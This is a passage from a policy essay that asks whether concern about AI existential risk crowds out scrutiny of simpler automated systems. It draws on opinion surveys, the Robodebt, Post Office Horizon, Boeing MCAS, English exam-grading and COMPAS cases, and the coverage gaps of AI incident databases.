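The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also crowded out other worries, the ratings of present harms would have fallen. Six of those seven results show a rise, although only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce that fall, and its figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point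 scale unlikely. The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests, but they lean against displacement. Participants in Study 3 also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments measured reactions to five headlines that people read once, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. Participants could also give every harm the top score, whereas a legislative committee has to choose which bills get a hearing.

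### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the critics' reasoning as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
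   - Political leaders aim their bills at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

The argument is valid, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute its premises. They accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. They argue that executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. Companies preoccupied with the future clearly care about present embarrassments too. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. And California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it did not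 cover smaller, specialised ones.

The paper also rejects the second premise, since attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. It cites evidence that web searches about AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, but concedes there may be some trade-offs. The paper is not a neutral assessment, since one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

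The reply on investment is persuasive, because ChatGPT is an obvious common cause. The California example is weaker, because legislators had to spend time on the bill before Newsom could veto it. A governor could also concentrate entirely on present harms such as deepfakes and still ignore benefit formulas. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords committee's warning that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. The near-term security risks the committee had in mind included cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, which also have little to do with Universal Credit.

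Defenders of the distraction argument can also answer that surveys measure the wrong thing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. Suppose a regulator has seven specialists checking hiring and benefit software. A new law requires it to examine the most capable AI models, and it moves four of the seven to that work. That leaves three people checking hiring and benefit software, even though the public may worry about hiring software as much as before.

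New duties have had to compete with old ones at the EPA. Congress gave the agency many new duties during the 1980s, yet its operating budget after inflation was the same in 1991 as in 1979, according to GAO figures that exclude Superfund and some large grants. Steady funding for AI ethics organisations does not rule out a similar squeeze inside regulators, or show how fast that funding would have grown without the talk of extinction. A better test would track regulators' staff and budgets before and after they took on advanced AI, and compare them with those of regulators that did not.

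### What Americans worried about in 2026

If policy directly followed public worry, American politicians would have had a clear direction on AI in 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The wording affected the size of the gap. In one survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% thought progress was too fast and 2% thought it was too slow.

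Many people took extinction seriously, but they also worried about misuse, the economy and politics. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which people feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than climate change.

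Concern about human extinction from AI depends on more than what AI can do. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so politics probably explains some of the difference.

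Broad worry had not produced the action people wanted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults found that people thought politicians had done too little to rein in AI, the Miami Herald reported. Warnings of extinction may be especially unlikely to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced sustained public campaigning, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, but they work for organisations with an interest in campaigning.

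That would fit the many state bills on companion chatbots. However, a count of chatbot bills cannot show how much time legislators gave to other software. The poll questions, like those in the German survey, were about "AI" or "technology" in general, not ordinary automated systems.

### When following public worry makes sense

The EPA's leaders saw some merit in public opinion. Thomas told the agency's magazine that the public cares whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and fairly shared. His staff had left those qualities out of their ranking, and he wanted the agency to keep them in mind. Frederick Allen, the team member who summarised the polls, thought the experts and the public had answered different questions. Experts tend to ask how much harm a problem does to the whole country, while most people ask what it could do to them.

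An invented example shows why the second question is reasonable. A waste site gives each of its 100 neighbours a 1 in 100 chance of cancer, so one case is expected. A household product gives each of 100 million users a 1 in 10 million chance, so ten cases are expected. The product therefore ranks first by expected harm. But each neighbour faces a far larger risk, the neighbours never agreed to it, and somebody else saved money by dumping the waste. A voter who understands the figures may still want the site cleaned up first.

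Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) defend a role for public values in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, who favoured expert cost-benefit analysis. They argue that rules about risk also endorse some cultural values over others. They acknowledge that expert analysis could protect the law from divisive fights over those values, but they would rather find procedures that let regulators respond to the public while remaining rational and respecting people's different outlooks.

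This defence covers values but not factual errors. Somebody who wants to clean up a waste site because the neighbours never consented to it is making a moral judgment, but somebody who believes the site kills thousands of people a year may be mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein propose remedies for such mistakes, including scientific peer review and a public database of risks. If people saw the best estimates and still put the waste site first, officials would have a good reason to listen.

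Consent, control and fairness are not clearly reasons to oversee advanced AI systems more closely than ordinary ones. An adult can usually decide not to use a chatbot, though a child may be less able to judge the danger. Nobody could opt out of a global catastrophe, but people who depend on Universal Credit cannot opt out of its payday rule either, and they have little money to absorb a loss. A lack of public concern about that rule would not show that people think it is fair, since they may not know about it.

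## Ordinary automated systems that harmed many people

Inquiries and courts in several countries have established how much harm some ordinary automated systems did and why nobody stopped it sooner. These cases are the critics' strongest evidence that such systems get a smaller share of oversight than their harm warrants. They are among the worst known cases, so they show how bad a failure can be but not how often failures happen.

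The cases also provide a test of the critics' explanation that officials overlook such software because it seems simple. People may instead have trusted the software too much, or its victims may have had too little power to make anyone listen. The official records should differ depending on the explanation. Officials who thought a system too dull to examine should have no file on it, whereas those who trusted it should have a file full of complaints they dismissed. If the victims were powerless, officials may have known about the fault and carried on anyway.

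### Robodebt and other guesses about income

The Australian government pays many benefits fortnightly, and claimants report their earnings for each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing those reports with tax records, which usually gave income for a whole year. If a claimant did not supply payslips, the department divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the claimant's earnings for every fortnight. Officials called this income averaging, and the public came to call the scheme Robodebt.

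Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100, the department would calculate that it had overpaid her by A$450 for each fortnight on benefits.

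(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450

Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with a steady income. It can also miss a real overpayment if someone earned most of their annual income while claiming benefits.

Peter Whiteford, the policy scholar who analysed the method for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not have steady earnings. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The department also left claimants to disprove debts, sometimes with payslips from years before, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

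Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people in four and a half years, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. In June 2026 the same court approved a further settlement, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the debts it tried to collect, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some of the people it pursued went without food, and some died by suicide.

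A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

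*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, recounts that Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government persisted with it for almost three more years. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The method's simplicity helped its critics, because seeing the mistake took no more maths than dividing a year's income by 26.

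Several oversight agencies also held inquiries, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears disputes over benefits, repeatedly ruled against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the department did not appeal them, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. The royal commission also found that government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, that ministers approved the scheme without seeing this warning, and that officials misled the ombudsman who investigated in 2017.

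The victims' lack of power explains much of the delay. Most were too poor to hire a lawyer, and the department could end an awkward case by dropping the debt. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, the department reduced it to zero, leaving the judge nothing to decide. The government did not concede until that November, in a second legal aid case brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

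The commission nevertheless treated automation as part of the problem. It recommended a body with power to monitor automated decisions, as The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reported. Such a body would need authority to demand documents and publish its findings, because the existing watchdogs had looked at Robodebt and failed to stop it.

South Africa's government also used a poor proxy for income. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. The welfare agency checks government databases and applicants' bank accounts. One test was whether an applicant had received any bank deposit, even though the money might be a loan or belong to somebody else. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits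 University, 2026) that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when new rules allowed only online applications. The government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group.

The rules for the grant changed along with the software, so the fall doesn't show how many people were wrongly refused. But the High Court ruled in January 2025 that several of the rules, including those authorising the bank and database checks, were unconstitutional. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026. Money again seems a better explanation than simplicity, since the government could use the lower numbers to cut the grant's budget by billions of rands. The system also drew attention despite being simple. A think tank and a campaign group brought the case, and the title of Gaffley's article calls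 the software "AI", although searching for bank deposits doesn't require AI.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, across its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as small businesses, recorded every sale and payment on it. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold, and the subpostmaster compared this with what was there. If the branch held less, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

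A software fault could create a shortfall without anybody taking money. Suppose a customer pays £500 into an account and the software records the payment twice. The branch's records now show an extra £1,000 in cash, but the drawer contains only an extra £500, so the subpostmaster appears to have lost or stolen the other £500.

The Post Office brought its own prosecutions for theft, fraud and false accounting. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Some of the increase could have come from the Post Office being more willing to prosecute rather than from faulty software, and a few of those convicted may have stolen. But years later nobody could reliably tell the guilty from the innocent, and in 2024 Parliament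 passed a law quashing the convictions as a group. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

English law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's records in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

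There is a practical case for this rule. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, points out that courts could not function without presumptions, because somebody would have to prove every routine fact in every case. A court can reasonably expect a driver who disputes a speeding fine to give some reason to doubt the camera. Subpostmasters were in a much worse position to do this, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, argued at her 2010 trial that she needed more of these records to defend herself. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

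*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, discusses a case that more than 500 claimants brought over the Post Office's Horizon software. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that Horizon could have caused false shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and blamed the Post Office's failures to investigate faults and to disclose what it knew. The presumption that computers work correctly was therefore only part of the cause. It allowed the Post Office, which withheld evidence of faults, to win prosecutions without proving that its software worked.

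Horizon gives the critics' explanation a little support. The presumption came from a rule about "mechanical instruments", a phrase that suggests speedometers and clocks. The Law Commission also thought about computers the way people think about simple machines, believing that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. But it argued for dropping the section 69 check partly because computers were becoming too complex for anyone to certify as the section required.

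In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby argues that people find computers so impressive that they assume computers must also be reliable. This fits Horizon better than blaming the software's apparent simplicity. Horizon did ordinary bookkeeping, but it ran on a national network that no branch could inspect. The Post Office spent years defending the software against complaints, so it had not overlooked it.

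Many subpostmasters were respected in their villages, and they were not destitute, but each faced the Post Office alone. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. Fraser's judgment came ten years later, but the government did not announce a law to clear everyone until January 2024, days after the television drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* made the case a national cause. Kuran and Sunstein's account of how alarm spreads would predict this, because viewers could now picture particular people whom the Post Office had ruined.

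Reform of the presumption has been slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it, and proposed a new rule covering accounting programs and fraud detection software but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Officials feared that restoring section 69 would require proof for every text message in a criminal trial. A New York agency had a similar fear about its spreadsheets. A minister suggested in February 2026 that change was coming, according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

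The presumption was still law the next month, when the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, complains that the government treats the problem as "too hard to deal with". Ministers preferred to act through the criminal courts' procedural rules, and one peer who welcomed this pointed out that doing so would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence under the hearsay rules, but the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October, did not change those rules.

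Beamish also described Capture, an older and much simpler accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but in March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. Beamish estimates that there are fewer than 30 Capture cases, and they received far less publicity than Horizon's. This could be because people neglect simpler software, or equally because there were so few victims and it happened so long ago.

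### How Boeing described MCAS

The engines on the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. A small vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

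The rule was simple, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two vanes at a time. If that vane stuck at a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. Pilots could correct this with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again a few seconds later. This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in total. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* gives the same total.

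In Boeing's first design, MCAS also needed a signal that the aircraft was turning or climbing hard, and it could move the tail only slightly. In 2016 Boeing dropped that condition, extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Several specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft, did not understand how much more powerful MCAS had become.

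Boeing's choice of words contributed to this. Minutes of a June 2013 company meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Staff proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, a function earlier 737s already had. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete function, so the FAA's reviewers saw it in fragments.

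Boeing's handling of MCAS is the best evidence in any of the cases that seeming simple can reduce scrutiny. Boeing expected a "new function" to attract more checking than an addition to an old one, so it presented MCAS as an addition. Its motive was commercial, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. MCAS therefore seemed minor because of how Boeing presented it, not because of the regulator's own first impression.

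Misplaced trust also played a part. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. In one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten and called the result catastrophic. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that the House committee investigating the crashes found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The better-known examples concerned other equipment, such as the rudder cables, so they show deference to Boeing rather than a special lack of interest in MCAS.

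The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but a later criminal case supports its account of concealment. In 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about how MCAS worked.

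The FAA did look closely at MCAS after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Despite this estimate of expected harm, the agency let the aircraft keep flying because it had warned pilots and was waiting for Boeing to change the software. By then the FAA was taking MCAS seriously, but it misjudged how long it could safely wait.

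### Who kept the overseers in the dark

Robodebt, Horizon and MCAS caused harm partly because the organisations that ran or built them withheld what they knew from the people meant to check them, a cause that is usually left out of explanations. Australian officials misled an ombudsman about Robodebt, the Post Office failed to disclose Horizon's software faults to defendants and courts, and Boeing employees deceived the FAA about MCAS. More interest from inspectors would not have made up for the missing information, such as the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt's income averaging.

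The critics' explanation could still be right, because a fault is easier to hide in a system that nobody finds interesting. But the concealment suggests a different remedy from the wider legal definition of AI that critics usually propose. Extending the definition to cover a division by 26 would have achieved little if officials could still withhold their lawyers' warnings. Powers to demand documents and penalties for misleading an inspector would have mattered more, and they would be just as useful against the maker of an advanced AI system.

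### England's exam grades

England's 2020 exam grading algorithm shows how quickly people can stop a simple system. After the government cancelled school exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in every subject from strongest to weakest. For large classes, Ofqual's statistical model ignored the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade the school should receive, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its pupils' earlier exam marks, then assigned the grades in rank order.

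Suppose a school has 20 pupils taking history, and the model allows it two As and six Bs. The top two pupils receive As and the next six receive Bs, even if the teacher is sure that five pupils deserve an A. A brilliant pupil could therefore get a lower grade because their school had poor past results. In classes of five or fewer, where past results are a poor guide, pupils kept the grades their teachers gave them. Small classes are more common in private schools, so their pupils tended to gain.

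Ofqual published the A-level results, which decide many university places, on 13 August. It had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government let them have the teacher's grade if it was higher. A teacher with enough time could have applied Ofqual's method on paper, though the prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

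The table compares how long it took to stop the harm in four of the cases. For Horizon, it includes only the prosecutions, because the effects on the people convicted lasted much longer.

| System | Harm begins | What stopped it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grading | August 2020 | The government restored the teachers' grades | 4 days |
| MCAS | October 2018 | Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 | about 4½ months |
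| Robodebt | 2015 | The government gave up averaging in November 2019 | over 4 years |
| Horizon | 1999 | The Post Office stopped prosecuting in 2015 | about 16 years |

All four systems did fairly ordinary work, and the most complex of them, Horizon, lasted longest, so apparent simplicity cannot explain how long each one lasted. The visibility of the harm explains it better. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning, their teachers could tell them which grades the model had lowered, and their parents were voters in every constituency. A plane crash is also impossible to miss. Robodebt's letters and Horizon's shortfalls reached people separately, and many recipients assumed that the mistake was their own.

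The grading model was an imperfect counterexample, because it received its most intense scrutiny only after it had done harm. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual expert help in April 2020, but Ofqual wanted the experts to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society considered too strict. Reversal also had a drawback, since teachers' predictions were generous and grades rose sharply that year. But ministers had an easy and obvious remedy, and a strong reason to use it.

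### COMPAS and the limits of attention

COMPAS, a risk score sold to American courts, has received more scholarly attention than many far more advanced systems. It rates a person's chance of committing another crime from 1 to 10, based on their criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. Judges in some places see the score when they decide on bail or a sentence.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those not charged with a new crime, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of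 white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the score flags | 500 | 300 |
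| Flagged but will not reoffend | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in Group 1 is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and others proved that no imperfect score can avoid every such imbalance when the groups reoffend at different rates. Courts have to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and they would face the same choice with a more intelligent program unless it predicted perfectly.

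COMPAS could also have been much simpler. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. So people do scrutinize unsophisticated systems, though perhaps only when those systems seem sophisticated. Northpointe kept its formula secret, and ProPublica called its investigation *Machine Bias*, which may have made a basic statistical tool seem cleverer than it was. But the story involved race and imprisonment, so it would have been important even if the public had known that the program did little more than weigh age and past convictions.

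This attention changed the law very little. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose judge had referred to his COMPAS score at sentencing, argued that he could not challenge a formula he was not allowed to see. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled against him, and the formula stayed secret. The court allowed judges to keep using the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about the score's limitations, including the concerns about race.

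## What AI incident databases record and miss

Individual scandals such as Robodebt cannot show whether ordinary automated systems do more harm overall than advanced ones. Several public databases list harm from AI, but counting their entries would compare the two fairly only if the databases recorded roughly the same share of failures from every type of system.

### From computer risks to AI incidents

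The RISKS Digest, an early collection of incidents, covered computers of every kind. The American computer scientist Peter Neumann began editing this online newsletter in August 1985, and its readers described computer failures and the harm they did. Readers could report a system without arguing that it was intelligent, so Robodebt, Horizon and MCAS would all have qualified.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) dates the first efforts to catalogue AI failures to 2018. Sean McGregor started one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, hoping that AI developers would learn from one another's failures. He took the idea from aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. Air accident investigators can examine the evidence directly, but the AI database depends on articles, mostly from the news, that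 the public submits and editors review.

A rival database, AIAAIC, has a broader name, "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", which should cover even the simplest software for administering benefits. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Agarwal and Nene criticise it for including entries that do not concern the behaviour of any AI system, such as one about smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI and another about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. The database's wide scope therefore lets in side effects of the AI industry as well as failures of simple automation.

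The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its first phase began in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then classify each event as an AI incident, a hazard or neither.

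The table paraphrases the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC definitions as given in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), and the OECD definition as given in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025).

| Database | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system |
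| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| OECD monitor | An event, or series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |

Two of the definitions require an AI system, which could exclude a calculation as simple as dividing by 26. AIAAIC's definition does not require one, but it excludes harms that never "become public". The OECD also lists hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so an advanced system can enter its monitor before it is in use. In February 2026 the monitor listed Tesla's plans to bring robotaxis and humanoid robots to Europe as a hazard, although according to the entry no incident had occurred.

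### Robodebt, MCAS and Horizon in the records

The AI Incident Database includes Robodebt as *Incident 57*, with links to 39 news reports. Someone who classified the entry for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that the system "does not meet the CSET definition for AI" and probably just followed rules. The editors have kept the entry, so they apply their own definition generously. Robodebt's nickname may have helped, since newspapers were writing about a "robo-debt" by 2017. The entry also wrongly lists "No" for public-sector use, so a researcher who filtered the database for government systems would miss one of its best-known failures.

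MCAS also appears in the AI Incident Database, where *Incident 3* describes the Lion Air crash. The Ethiopian Airlines crash appears only as an unreviewed "variant" at the bottom of that page. According to the CSET note, it is "unclear" whether MCAS used machine learning or only sophisticated rules.

The OECD monitor has at least two entries for the same two crashes, and each entry covers both. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) covers allegations that Boeing staff misled regulators, and OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) covers the changes regulators demanded four months later. The June entry classifies MCAS as AI because it made automated decisions from sensor data, a criterion that a thermostat also meets.

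Web searches turn up no entry for Horizon in any of the three databases, but this is weak evidence of absence because search engines do not index every record. The CCRC, the official body that reviews possible wrongful convictions, considers Horizon the most widespread miscarriage of justice it has seen and attributes the convictions to "faulty IT systems". Omitting Horizon would still be consistent with the definition of an AI database, because Horizon is bookkeeping software. But a database that excludes bookkeeping software cannot be used to compare its harms with those of AI.

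These checks partly support and partly weaken the critics' case. Editors and language models have used the word "AI" loosely enough to include two quite simple systems, so simplicity does not automatically exclude a system. But both cases had already become international news or a national scandal.

### Six steps from failure to entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps a failure has to pass through before it appears in a database. Losses compound from step to step. The table follows 10,000 chatbot failures and 10,000 benefit formula failures through these steps. The percentages are invented, and each is the share of the remaining failures that pass that step.

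| Step | What has to happen | Chatbot failures left | Benefit formula failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | 8,000 (80%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure | 8,000 (100%) | 500 (10%) |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record and it survives | 7,200 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | 3,600 (50%) | 90 (20%) |
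| Capture | The database picks up the report | 1,800 (50%) | 45 (50%) |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 1,800 (100%) | 18 (40%) |

The two systems fail equally often, but the chatbot has 100 times as many entries. Attribution makes the largest difference. If people recognised every failure of the formula as an AI failure, it would have 180 entries instead of 18.

AI incident databases would probably miss Universal Credit's payday rule at the attribution stage. Claimants noticed their payments rising and falling, and the Court of Appeal left a detailed public record, but the judges applied ordinary public law and had no reason to call it an AI failure. The process failed earlier for Horizon's false shortfalls, at detection because many subpostmasters blamed themselves, and at disclosure because the Post Office withheld the records of faults.

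Only attribution and scope depend on whether people think of a system as AI, while the other steps depend more on the harm and its victims. Mengesha and colleagues judge that databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who have the resources to complain, and least likely to include slow, scattered harm to marginalised people. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anybody having named the problem. The same harm would be just as hard to find if an advanced system caused it. Ordinary software may therefore be missing from the databases largely because of the people it harms, as the Robodebt and Horizon cases also suggest.

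Which incidents get recorded depends on a small number of volunteers. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors said they simply read an article and then submitted it, though some also run searches. The work used to be even more concentrated. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had reported about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The *Guardian* supplied more articles than any other newspaper.

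A few people's interests can shape an incident database. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire by sound, and suspected that the number reflected the interests of a small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance. One prolific contributor told the researchers that he or she stopped adding articles when new ones repeated what was already there, or when time ran out.

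### Twelve entries and up to 110,025 harms

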